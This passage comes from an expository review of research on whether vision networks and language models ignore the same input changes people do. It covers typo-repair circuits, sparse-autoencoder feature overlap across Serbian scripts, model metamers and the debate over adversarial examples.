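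van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, seem at first to offer stronger support for the shared task. They trained a network on 10,000 Finnish words, and its layers reproduced three successive brain responses that 15 readers had shown in an earlier study. The first response is larger for words hidden in visual noise, the second for letters than for other symbols, and the third for word-like strings than for strings of consonants. The network never saw noisy words, symbols or consonant strings in training. But the researchers had adjusted its design and training until the pattern matched, so it shows that a network can process words in these stages, not that any network that learns to read will do so. It had also learned to classify photographs first, like the network of Agrawal and Dehaene.

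The evidence supports convergence, but only in vision. Systems that have learned to recognise objects tend to represent letter shapes in ways that resemble ours, and training on words adds a code for letter order. The reading task alone doesn't guarantee this resemblance. Janini and colleagues' letter network sorts letters into the same 26 classes as people do, but differs from people in which letters it represents as similar. A test with clearly printed letters would hardly distinguish the network from a human reader. Blurred or damaged letters might, because the network should then confuse different pairs of letters than people do.

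## Measurements inside language models

A model's answers show which inputs it treats as the same, but not how it does so. A system that sorts each word's inner letters might give the same answers as a model that can read "probelm" as "problem". Measuring what happens between the text and the answer can help distinguish them.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called a state, for each token. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feedforward layers, made of simple units called neurons, update each token's state separately.

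### The same answer by different routes

People read "56 + 14" as the same sum whether it appears as typed text or as a picture. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) examined how three vision-language models handle text and image versions of five tasks, including arithmetic and counting objects. For each version, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that could reproduce most of the model's performance on its own. On average, the text and image sets shared 18% of their parts.

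Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also swapped components between the two versions. Swapping those that process the question or produce the answer made little difference to performance, but swapping those that process the picture or the typed sum lowered it a lot. The models therefore take in the two forms of "56 + 14" differently and then handle them in much the same way, though mostly with different components. A low overlap between components is weak evidence that a model has two concepts where people have one. Checking whether one component can stand in for another is more informative.

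A change at one level of a model may not appear at the next, so some researchers measure several levels at once. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does this for six kinds of corrupted text, recording changes in the output, internal states and individual attention heads.

### How a model puts a split word back together

A typo usually breaks a common word's single token into pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, investigated how models recover the word, mainly using a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They first split correctly spelled words, for example feeding the model "cats" as "ca" and "ts", which doesn't change the text a reader sees. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) draws the same distinction between dividing a text into different tokens, which leaves the visible text unchanged, and adding a typo, which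 changes both the tokens and the visible text.

At each layer, Kaplan and colleagues compared the state of the last piece, "ts", with the vectors the model uses as starting states for the tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a success if the closest vector belonged to "cats". The success rate peaked at more than 80% around the middle of the model. When they added typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the rate peaked at about 40%, although 66% of the misspelled words matched the original in at least one layer.

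The model seems to do this in two steps. In the first few layers, attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one. Feedforward layers then add something close to the vector for the whole word. To test the second step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feedforward updates that resembled the whole word's vector. The success rate fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

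This is partly true by construction, because they deleted updates that pointed towards the word and then found that the state pointed towards it less. They avoided this problem in their other test by measuring the model's answers. They split the names of countries and asked for the capitals. The model got 88% right with no updates deleted, 74% after they deleted random updates, and 41% after they deleted the updates that resembled the country's name, so the model uses the rebuilt word to recall facts. Both tests used correctly spelled words, so they don't show that the model repairs a typo in the same way.

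A model that matched every string to some word would also do well on the first measure. Kaplan and colleagues have some evidence that models don't do this. They made non-words by shuffling the pieces of real words, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart with 89% accuracy from the model's state at the last piece. Shuffled pieces are easy to recognize as non-words, though, so a harder control would be to misspell CAPER as CAMPER and check that the state moves to the new word.

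### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons that specifically handle typos. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). To create typos, they inserted a random letter or digit into important words, as in "a youneg s5wan".

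A typo also changes the number of tokens, so a neuron might respond to the extra pieces instead of the misspelling. The researchers therefore made a third version with correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one. They scored each neuron by

typo score = activity with typos − the larger of (activity on clean text, activity on split text)

and called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". Then they switched these neurons off. The table gives the share of correct answers for three sizes of Gemma 2, with one typo in the misspelled definitions. (The clean scores start at 100% because the researchers kept only definitions that each model could already answer.)

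| Model and text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2 billion parameters, typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9 billion parameters, clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 9 billion parameters, typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27 billion parameters, clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 27 billion parameters, typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The typo neurons matter more than random neurons, but in all three models, switching them off hurt performance on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text, so their name is misleading. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process grammar or the structure of words.

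The evidence for attention heads that specialize in typos is weaker still. The heads that reacted most to typos tended to spread their attention widely, which is consistent with the model using context to guess the word. But in the two larger models, switching off random heads hurt performance more than switching off these heads.

Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted. They made some progress by comparing typos that the model overcame with typos that led to a wrong answer. When the model answered correctly, more typo neurons were active between a fifth and two fifths of the way through it, so the neurons in that range are the best candidates for repairing typos.

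A neuron can also respond to a typo simply because the model registers the misspelling, as people often do without misreading the word.

### Splitting a state into features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few items from a long list:

state ≈ constant + z₁ × e₁ + z₂ × e₂ + …

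Each e is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. The list may contain tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the z's to zero for any given state. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

This lets researchers compare two inputs. They list the features active for each and divide the number the lists share by the total number of distinct features. For example, a sentence in Latin script might activate features for "river", "cold", "morning", "past tense" and "Latin letters", while the same sentence in Cyrillic activates the first four and "Cyrillic letters". The lists share four of six distinct features, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The features for meaning all match, but the difference in script lowers the score by a third from its maximum of 1.

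### One sentence in two scripts

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without changing the words. Serbian readers use both scripts, so the conversion is human-invariant when they judge what a sentence means, but it gives a language model completely different tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used this conversion to test whether features depend on meaning or spelling.

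Karne wrote 30 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google's translation service turned them into Serbian, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 checked the translations. Karne then ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In three or four layers of each model, Karne recorded which of 65,536 features were active at the last token of each sentence.

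| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, both Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, both Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, different scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

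If the same number of features is active in each script, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the features active in one script are also active in the other. For unrelated sentences, the figure is about 44%.

Karne concludes that changing the script disturbs the features less than paraphrasing does. This is true on average and in the three larger models, but in the smallest model paraphrases scored clearly higher. In that model, two unrelated sentences in Latin script scored 0.49, almost as high as the same sentence in two scripts, so its features seem to depend on the alphabet nearly as much as on the content. In the largest model, the same sentence in two scripts scored 0.65 and unrelated sentences about 0.21. The increase with model size is the most convincing part of the result, and it fits the view that more capable models come closer to human concepts.

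### How far the Serbian result goes

Thirty sets of sentences are enough to distinguish 0.58 from 0.28, but they are weaker evidence of a difference between 0.58 and 0.54. That smaller gap also depends on how freely Karne paraphrased. A paraphrase that changed one word would have scored higher than one that changed every word, and a free paraphrase may also shift the meaning slightly.

The study has no meaning-changing edits similar in size to its meaning-preserving ones. An unrelated sentence is easy to tell apart from the original because it differs in both wording and meaning. If the features for "The river was cold" in Latin script overlapped more with those for "The river was warm" in Latin script than with those for the same sentence in Cyrillic, they would reflect wording more than meaning.

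Measuring only the last token is also a limitation. Its state gathers information about the whole sentence, but the model mainly uses that state to predict what comes next, and it may no longer contain much about individual words. If the sentences ended in a full stop, the last token would also have been the same in both scripts. That would raise the scores of unrelated sentences too, so it can't explain the difference between the scores of unrelated and identical sentences.

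Karne's models were probably trained on plenty of Serbian in both scripts. They could have learned that two spellings of a word are equivalent because the spellings appear in similar contexts. Karne argues against memorisation because a sentence and its paraphrase in the other script still scored 0.47, though the two are unlikely to occur together in training. This is evidence that the models didn't just memorise pairs of sentences, but they could still have learned pairs of words. We also can't infer from the result how a model will treat a mixture of alphabets that was rare in its training data, such as "hаrdware" with one Cyrillic letter.

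The choice of readers matters for the same reason. Someone who reads only Latin script can't recover a Cyrillic sentence, so a model that matched that person would fail Karne's test.

Karne also didn't intervene in the models, so it's unclear whether a model uses the shared features to answer questions about the sentence or whether they have little influence on what it does.

### Languages whose scripts stay apart

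Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used software to rewrite languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters and compared the neurons and features associated with each version. Overlap between the two versions was typically below 0.3, and overlap with English was near zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi changed most of the associated units.

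The separation persisted in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text reasonably well. It also lasted beyond the first layers, where it would be unsurprising because the tokens differ. In the smallest Llama model tested, the overlap between neurons rose to only about 0.3 in the middle layers.

Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues kept only units that respond mainly to one language. Their method would leave out a feature for "river" that responds in all of them. A model could share most of its features for meaning across scripts and still have separate markers for "Hindi in its own script" and "Hindi in Latin letters". The materials also differ. Serbian readers see both scripts every day, whereas few people read automatically romanised Chinese, which also merges characters that sound alike.

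In Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Verma and colleagues took neurons that responded to Hindi only in its own script and replaced their activity with its average on English text. The model began to write fluent English. Doing the same to neurons that responded to Hindi in both of the scripts tested raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by only 5%. So the script-specific neurons help determine which language the model writes in, which is a reasonable thing for a model to represent.

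According to their summary, generation depends most on units that surface changes don't affect. This fits the results of another experiment, in which they shuffled the words within sentences. Switching off the units that persisted after the shuffling raised the model's perplexity on Hindi 2.8 times. But the romanisation results conflict with the summary, because the script-specific neurons had the larger effect there.

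### Changes around a sentence

Adding a sentence or a label can change the context of a request without changing the request itself. In October, Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 27 autoencoders from eight language models. They altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and always measured the features at the same word, the last in a phrase they left unchanged. Their example is a sentence about Maya, who bought two tickets for a jazz concert.

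| Change | Example | Feature overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | A note about bicycles, to be ignored, comes first | 0.36 |
| Instruction | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Format | "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Word replaced | Maya becomes Olivia | 0.78 |

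Mei and Ma's main measure covers only features that shift in a consistent direction across several versions of a change. By that measure too, context and formatting had more effect than small edits in all 27 autoencoders.

The changes weren't matched for size, and longer additions generally caused larger shifts. Some of the shift is also appropriate, because a model that predicts the next word should keep track of both the office window and Maya, as a person reading about them would. In Pythia, an older model, blocking attention to the added context removed more than 90% of the typical response to it.

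In the last row, changing Maya to Olivia changes who bought the tickets, yet it disturbed the features least. Putting "Prompt:" in front changes no fact about the concert but disturbed them far more. Raw overlap therefore can't measure whether the meaning has stayed the same.

The size of the shift in features is also a poor guide to how a program that uses them will behave. Mei and Ma trained simple classifiers to judge from the features whether a request was harmful. The six changes altered between 4% and 10% of the judgements, far fewer than the shifts in features might suggest. For Llama 3.1, extra punctuation changed slightly more judgements than formatting did (7.1% against 6.9%), although formatting moved the features much more.

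### An eye in words, symbols and code

A drawing can also exist as text. ASCII art builds a picture from keyboard characters, and SVG code describes shapes, such as a circle with a given centre and radius. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responded to the word for eyes in several languages, to an @ serving as an eye in an ASCII face, and to the small circles that form the eyes in an SVG face. The researchers had removed any code comments that named the parts. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

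These forms have almost no characters in common, so a table of look-alike characters couldn't produce the match. The feature also depended on context, as it should. An @ affected it beneath the outline of a head but not on its own.

One of the failures involved a change that people would ignore. In a human-drawn SVG of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded. When the researchers moved the nose's code below that of the eyes, the nose features appeared. This change doesn't alter the finished picture as long as the shapes don't overlap. The model reads the code in order, so it probably had too little context to recognise the nose when it got there. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's concept of a nose.

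The researchers could also change drawings by adjusting the features. Suppressing a "smile" feature turned a face's mouth into a frown in both SVG and ASCII art, and strengthening a "cat" feature added ears and whiskers. These changes are better evidence of a shared concept than feature activity alone. They mostly involve features that prompt the model to produce something, which worked better for changing drawings than features that respond to it. Anthropic presents all of these findings as preliminary, and the examples don't show how many features fail to carry over from prose to drawings.

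### What the missing overlap could mean

In Karne's study, roughly a quarter of the features differed between the two scripts. Some of these features must encode the script itself, because a text in Cyrillic should normally continue in Cyrillic, and the model couldn't reliably do this if all its internal states were identical in both scripts. Researchers could estimate how many there are by finding the features that respond to Cyrillic whatever the sentence says, and then exclude them from the count.

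Some of the rest may come from the autoencoder. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts resembling those that activate a given feature. People confirmed the resemblance, but many features with a clear meaning often failed to activate on the new texts, and this happened more in larger autoencoders. A feature for "river" might therefore fail to activate on one version of a sentence even though the model's state contains the concept. Mei and Ma also cite work on absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one that seems to cover the same cases.

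Retraining the same kind of autoencoder can also produce different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. Many features appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as capital letters or parts of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

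A change of script or spelling would switch such features on and off, so overlap scores that weight every feature equally may exaggerate how differently a model treats two spellings. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the model's state in every run, which suggests that they reflect real surface information rather than noise and that only the division into features is arbitrary. Researchers could report the overlap for stable features separately.

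The model may still have a somewhat different concept in each script. Counting features can't establish this, but an intervention could. Researchers could ask a question about a Cyrillic sentence, replace the features that differ between the Cyrillic and Latin versions with the Latin ones, and check how the answer changes. If the answer has the same content but is now in Latin letters, the features represented the script. If the content changes, the two versions had different meanings for the model. If nothing changes, the difference was irrelevant to that question, and could have come from the autoencoder or from information that wasn't needed to answer. The same swap with a sentence about a different river should change the content. If it doesn't, the method is too weak to detect a difference in meaning.

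## Starting from what models ignore and checking people

The tests so far mostly begin with a change that someone thought of, such as a typo or a new font. Researchers can also start from the model, by searching for inputs it treats as the same and then asking people whether they agree. A computer can try far more candidates than a person could invent.

### How to make a model metamer

The idea comes from colour vision. People have three kinds of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each kind of sensor responds the same way to both. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers and use them to work out which differences the eye discards.

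A model metamer does the same job for a network. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues started with a natural image or sound and recorded how one layer of a network responded to it. They then fed in random noise and measured how far the layer's response was from the one they wanted. If a is the response to the original and a′ is the response to the noise, a standard measure is

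mismatch = ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Calculus shows how to alter each pixel to reduce the mismatch. The researchers make a small alteration and repeat the process until the two responses are nearly equal.

Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds the brightness of two pixels. The original pixels are 3 and 5, so the unit outputs 8. If a noise image starts with pixels of 1 and 1, raising both equally until the unit outputs 8 gives 4 and 4. The layer's output is the same for both images, so later layers can't recover the difference if this layer is their only input.

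The last step is to ask people to identify the finished metamer. If they recognise the original object, they also ignore the differences that the network ignores. If they don't, the network has discarded information that people use.

### What people saw and heard

Feather and colleagues published a larger version of the experiment in 2023. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how they used more than a dozen vision networks to generate metamers of objects from 16 categories, and two hearing networks to generate metamers of spoken words from a list of 793. People could recognise some of the metamers made from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those made from deep layers. According to MIT News' report, *Study*, the images mostly looked like static and the sounds like meaningless noise.

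A metamer matches the whole response of a layer, including anything in it that might mark the image as strange, so the result reflects more than the fact that a classifier has to put every input, even static, into some category such as "bear". The result is limited, though, because the networks had trained on natural images and nothing had penalised them for confusing a bear with static. Like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, the failure lies outside the cases that training covered.

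Other networks also failed to recognise one network's metamers, which led Feather's co-author Josh McDermott to call these invariances idiosyncratic. In the same experiment, how well other networks recognised a network's metamers strongly predicted how well people did, according to Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. This fits the idea that networks share some concepts with one another and with people, but that each also has its own quirks. Researchers can therefore screen metamers with other networks before paying for human volunteers.

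Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable than any other remedy the researchers tried. It adds inputs to the training data that have been changed to make a network give the wrong answer, in ways people hardly notice, and labels them correctly. People still recognised the resulting metamers less well than the originals. The improvement also seemed unrelated to how well the training protected a network from attack, and Feather told MIT News that the team didn't know why the training helped.

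### The search affects the answer

A network ignores an enormous number of differences, and a search finds only some of them. Nanda and colleagues, whose measure of overlap came up earlier, found that this explains why previous studies had disagreed about whether deep layers share human invariances. They minimised

mismatch + λ × R

where R is an extra penalty on the image and λ sets its weight. They compared three versions. The first had no penalty, like Feather's method. The second penalised fine-grained noise, which pushes the image towards looking natural. The third penalised any resemblance to the original. The table gives the percentage of finished images that were closer in appearance to the original than to the noise they started from.

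| Network and training images | No penalty | Pushed to look natural | Pushed away from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs, standard training | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet50, photographs, adversarial training | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet18, small pictures, standard training | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet18, small pictures, adversarial training | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| VGG16, small pictures, adversarial training | 0% | 41% | 1% |

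The second search shows whether a network has some invariances that people share, and the third shows whether it has some that they don't. A network can have both kinds. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks using the search without a penalty, which is sensible, although that search doesn't sample a network's invariances at random either.

A program called LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people, produced these scores. It was much stricter than people. In a survey using images from the first search, people matched 99.5% of the adversarially trained ResNet50's images to the original, while LPIPS matched about half. The third column has a more serious problem, because the search used LPIPS to push images away from the original and the researchers then used LPIPS to score the result, without surveying people about these images. The low scores therefore show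 that the search can find images LPIPS fails to match to the original, but not how often people would fail to match them.

### Newer ways to search

If each network has its own quirks, a metamer made for several networks at once should avoid many of them. Lukas and colleagues made such metamers by adjusting an image for a few steps with one network, then the next, cycling through the group repeatedly. On average, other networks recognised about 42% of the metamers made from late layers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, worked best. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often couldn't classify.

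The study had no human participants, so it calls some metamers "human-like" based on other networks' responses and measures of image quality. Feather's finding makes other networks a reasonable substitute for people when a metamer comes from a single network. That finding may not hold for images built to suit several networks, because similar networks could recognize those images better than people do.

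In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to set the size of each image change. They altered the texture of a photograph in directions taken from different layers of an adversarially trained network. A volunteer saw the photograph and the altered version for a fifth of a second each, then one of them again, and had to say which it was. The change became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, a procedure that converges on the size people detect about 71% of the time. The eight volunteers needed bigger changes when the direction came from the network's first layer than from later ones, and this held across several measures of image difference. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well at the early stage.

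This result seems to reverse Feather's because the two experiments test different requirements for a good match. Metamers test whether people also miss the differences that a layer discards, and a first layer discards so little that its metamers look almost normal. The newer method tests whether people notice the differences that a layer responds to. A first layer responds to a lot of texture that people miss, and they were more likely than usual to miss it here because the pictures appeared to one side of where they were looking.

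These methods use calculations from inside the network, but *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs only the network's responses. A program generates a batch of images and selects those that differ most from a reference image while keeping one unit, such as the output for "cup", responding about as strongly as before. It then varies the selected images and repeats the process. The researchers could measure the difference in pixels or in the responses of a middle or deep layer. The method might also work on neurons in a living brain, where such internal calculations aren't possible, but so far the researchers have only simulated those recordings.

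Twenty-five people sorted the images into 12 categories. As with metamers, images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from a standard one. But the gap narrowed when the search maximised differences in deeper layers, because people recognised fewer of the adversarially trained network's images and more of the standard network's. Adversarial training therefore seems to have improved the network's tolerance of changes in contrast and brightness more than of changes in pose.

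The search uses a loose standard for counting an image as equivalent. In one check, the unit's response fell by an average of 34%. The image generator was also trained on natural images, so it was unlikely to produce the kind of static that Feather found. In that respect, the search resembles the one that Nanda and colleagues pushed towards natural-looking images.

### New picture, same answer

Some metamers look like static, but Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced images that people can recognise as something entirely different from the class the network chooses. They built a network that loses no information, so that they could run it backwards from its last layer to an image. It used only part of that layer to choose a class (1,000 numbers for photographs, or ten for handwritten digits). They took those numbers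 from one image and the rest of the layer from another, then ran the network backwards.

The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as it had given the first. The network was about as accurate as VGG19, a standard network. It misclassified 29.5% of ordinary photographs, compared with 28.7% for VGG19. The researchers got nearly the same result from an ordinary network, which can't run backwards, by gradually adjusting images.

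They trace the failure to how classifiers learn. Training rewards a network for getting the label right, and not for using all the evidence. The information that an image x carries about its label y divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

Here s is the part of the last layer that chooses the class, n is the rest, and the last term is what n adds once s is known. If every cat in the training photographs has whiskers and pointed ears, the network can put the whiskers in s and leave the ears in n. The ears then add nothing, because the whiskers already determine the class. But the network will label an image "cat" if it combines a cat's whiskers with the rest of a dog, even though it looks like a dog to people. The proposed remedy is to train a second classifier to guess the label from n alone and penalise the network when that classifier succeeds, which forces the evidence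 out of n.

Resistance to small changes can make this problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more prone to excessive invariance than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked classifiers that were mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer after any sufficiently small change. They found changes within the guaranteed range that altered the class people saw, so the guarantee ensured that the classifier's answer would be wrong. Similarly, a text model that gave the same answer after any one-letter change would have to treat "hardwire" and "hardware" as the same word.

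Feather's finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable to people probably differs from this one because the training covered changes of a different size. Very small changes to a photograph seldom turn one animal into another, so ignoring them brings a network closer to people. On a handwritten digit, changing a few pixels can be enough to change the number. Adversarial training helps as long as the changes it covers are smaller than the smallest change that matters to people.

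### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that when a change people ignore alters a network's answer, the network may be relying on real evidence that people can't see.

They define a feature as any measurement f(x) of an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, f is useful if

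average of y × f(x) > 0

which means that f tends to point to the correct class. It is also robust if the average stays positive after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A measure of furriness might be robust. A faint pattern of pixels might be useful without being robust, because a small change can reverse it.

To test whether such patterns exist, they slightly changed a picture of, say, a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to every picture, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on the collection and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

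| Training pictures | Accuracy on small pictures, 10 classes | Accuracy on photographs, 9 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, if every dog has the label "cat", a network that relies on what people see should learn to call dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. Instead, the network scored far above chance, so the invisible changes must have carried information about real cats. Different networks can learn the same invisible patterns, which would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. On this view, adversarial examples look like mistakes only because people judge similarity in their own way.

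*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six responses. Two of the commentators were sceptical at first but repeated the relabelling experiment successfully, and nobody reported a failure to replicate. The commentators argued instead about what the result meant.

Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of features that people do use. These traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points in the experiment with random labels, but Goh found no sign of them in the version with fixed wrong labels. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify real images from another network's ordinary mistakes, so the relabelled pictures may be one example of a more general effect, in which wrong labels still pass on what the first network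 learned. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that the effect is general.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing about real images. These examples seem to be faults in one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled out such cases, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates them from the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. It calls blind spots in a particular set of model weights "adversarial bugs". A mismatch between a network and people therefore may or may not be an error.

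Nelson Goodman posed an older version of this problem. He asked why we expect emeralds to be green rather than "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. All the emeralds seen so far fit both descriptions. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out useful categories. That is a reason to trust our categories, but not to reject others. A network might find useful patterns in protein chains, for example, that no person could see.

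The patterns that networks use may also be artefacts, which fall between real patterns and noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. The drop is an artefact of how sound reaches the listener. It misleads anyone who doesn't know the cause, but someone who does can use it to work out the train's speed. If the networks' patterns are similarly produced by the way networks process images, we need to understand where they come from to decide whether to rely on them.

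If a network identifies birds partly by a pattern people can't see, its concept of a bird differs from ours, however reliable the pattern is. Its reliability still matters for deciding whether to train the network to ignore it. For example, a text model that warns when "pаypal" contains a Cyrillic а is using evidence that readers can't see, and nobody should train it to stop.

Networks may also rely on different patterns from people even when people can see everything. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) had people and networks uncover red tiles on a seven-by-seven board. On some boards the red tiles followed a rule, such as forming a rectangle. Other boards had similar statistics, including how often neighbouring tiles matched, but did not follow the rule. People did better on the boards with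 rules, and the networks did slightly better on the others. The networks had trained on both kinds of board and the people on neither, so experience may explain some of the difference.

### Small changes that sway people

People ignore small random changes to images, but *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found other small changes that people don't ignore, contrary to what this debate assumes. The researchers used networks to design small changes to photographs of animals, then showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories.

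They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 pixel values. Their main limit was 30, or about 8% of the full brightness range for each value if the change is spread evenly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a blog post about the study, notes that two photographs from the same collection typically differ by about 130 by this measure.

Changes designed with a standard network had almost no effect on people. Those designed with an adversarially trained network stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The disruption was similar for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. People still typically needed changes about twice as large as the networks did for the same effect.

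A perturbation test uses people's answers to decide what a picture shows, so these people's answers count as correct. It was wrong to assume that people ignore every change of this size because they ignore random ones. Checking altered items with people therefore matters most when a program has searched for the alterations, because it may have found one of the rare changes that people respond to.

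The blog post presents the study as an encouraging sign that adversarial training brings networks' categories closer to ours. It also describes attacks on an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. The most effective attacks remove part of a 9's loop to make it a 7 or a 4, which would change a person's answer too. One commenter objects that such training may only make a network rely less on certain features, without fixing the underlying problem. The training also requires someone to specify which changes shouldn't matter, and nobody has such a list for a complex judgement.

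### A metamer test for written words

These experiments used photographs, simple grids, spoken words and handwritten digits. It isn't clear whether anyone has run a metamer test on written words, but the method would need little change for a model that reads images. Researchers would record how a layer responds to a picture of the word "hardware", adjust noise until the layer responds in the same way, and ask readers to type the word they see. Typing is better than choosing from a list, where a reader who can make out only an h and a w might still pick the right word.

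Researchers should also make metamers of "hardwire". Otherwise, a smudged image that could be read as either word might count as a success. Starting some searches from a picture of "software" instead of noise would show whether the model discards so much information that an image readable as one word can be a metamer of another. Because the choice of search method matters so much, researchers should use several and report the results separately.

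The network that Agrawal and Dehaene trained to read locates the middle letters of a word only roughly, so a metamer of "problem" might be the misspelling "probelm". The network would pass the test in that case, because readers would still recognize the word, but it would fail if they saw only static.

A text model is harder to test because a letter can't change by 1%. Researchers would have to replace characters one at a time and keep the replacements that bring the model's response closer to the target, much as Tausani's program does with images. They would also need to decide which response to match. A language model has to keep track of exact wording to continue a text, so few readable strings may closely match its internal state. Many more would lead it to give the same answer to a question.

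For example, researchers could search for strings that can replace "hardware" in the question "What does a hardware shop sell?" without much changing the model's probabilities for "hammers" and "nails". They would then ask readers the altered question. "Ironmonger's" would be a good result, since British readers would give much the same answer. A string of punctuation marks would be a bad result, because the model would be treating it as equivalent to "hardware" when readers couldn't tell which word it had replaced.
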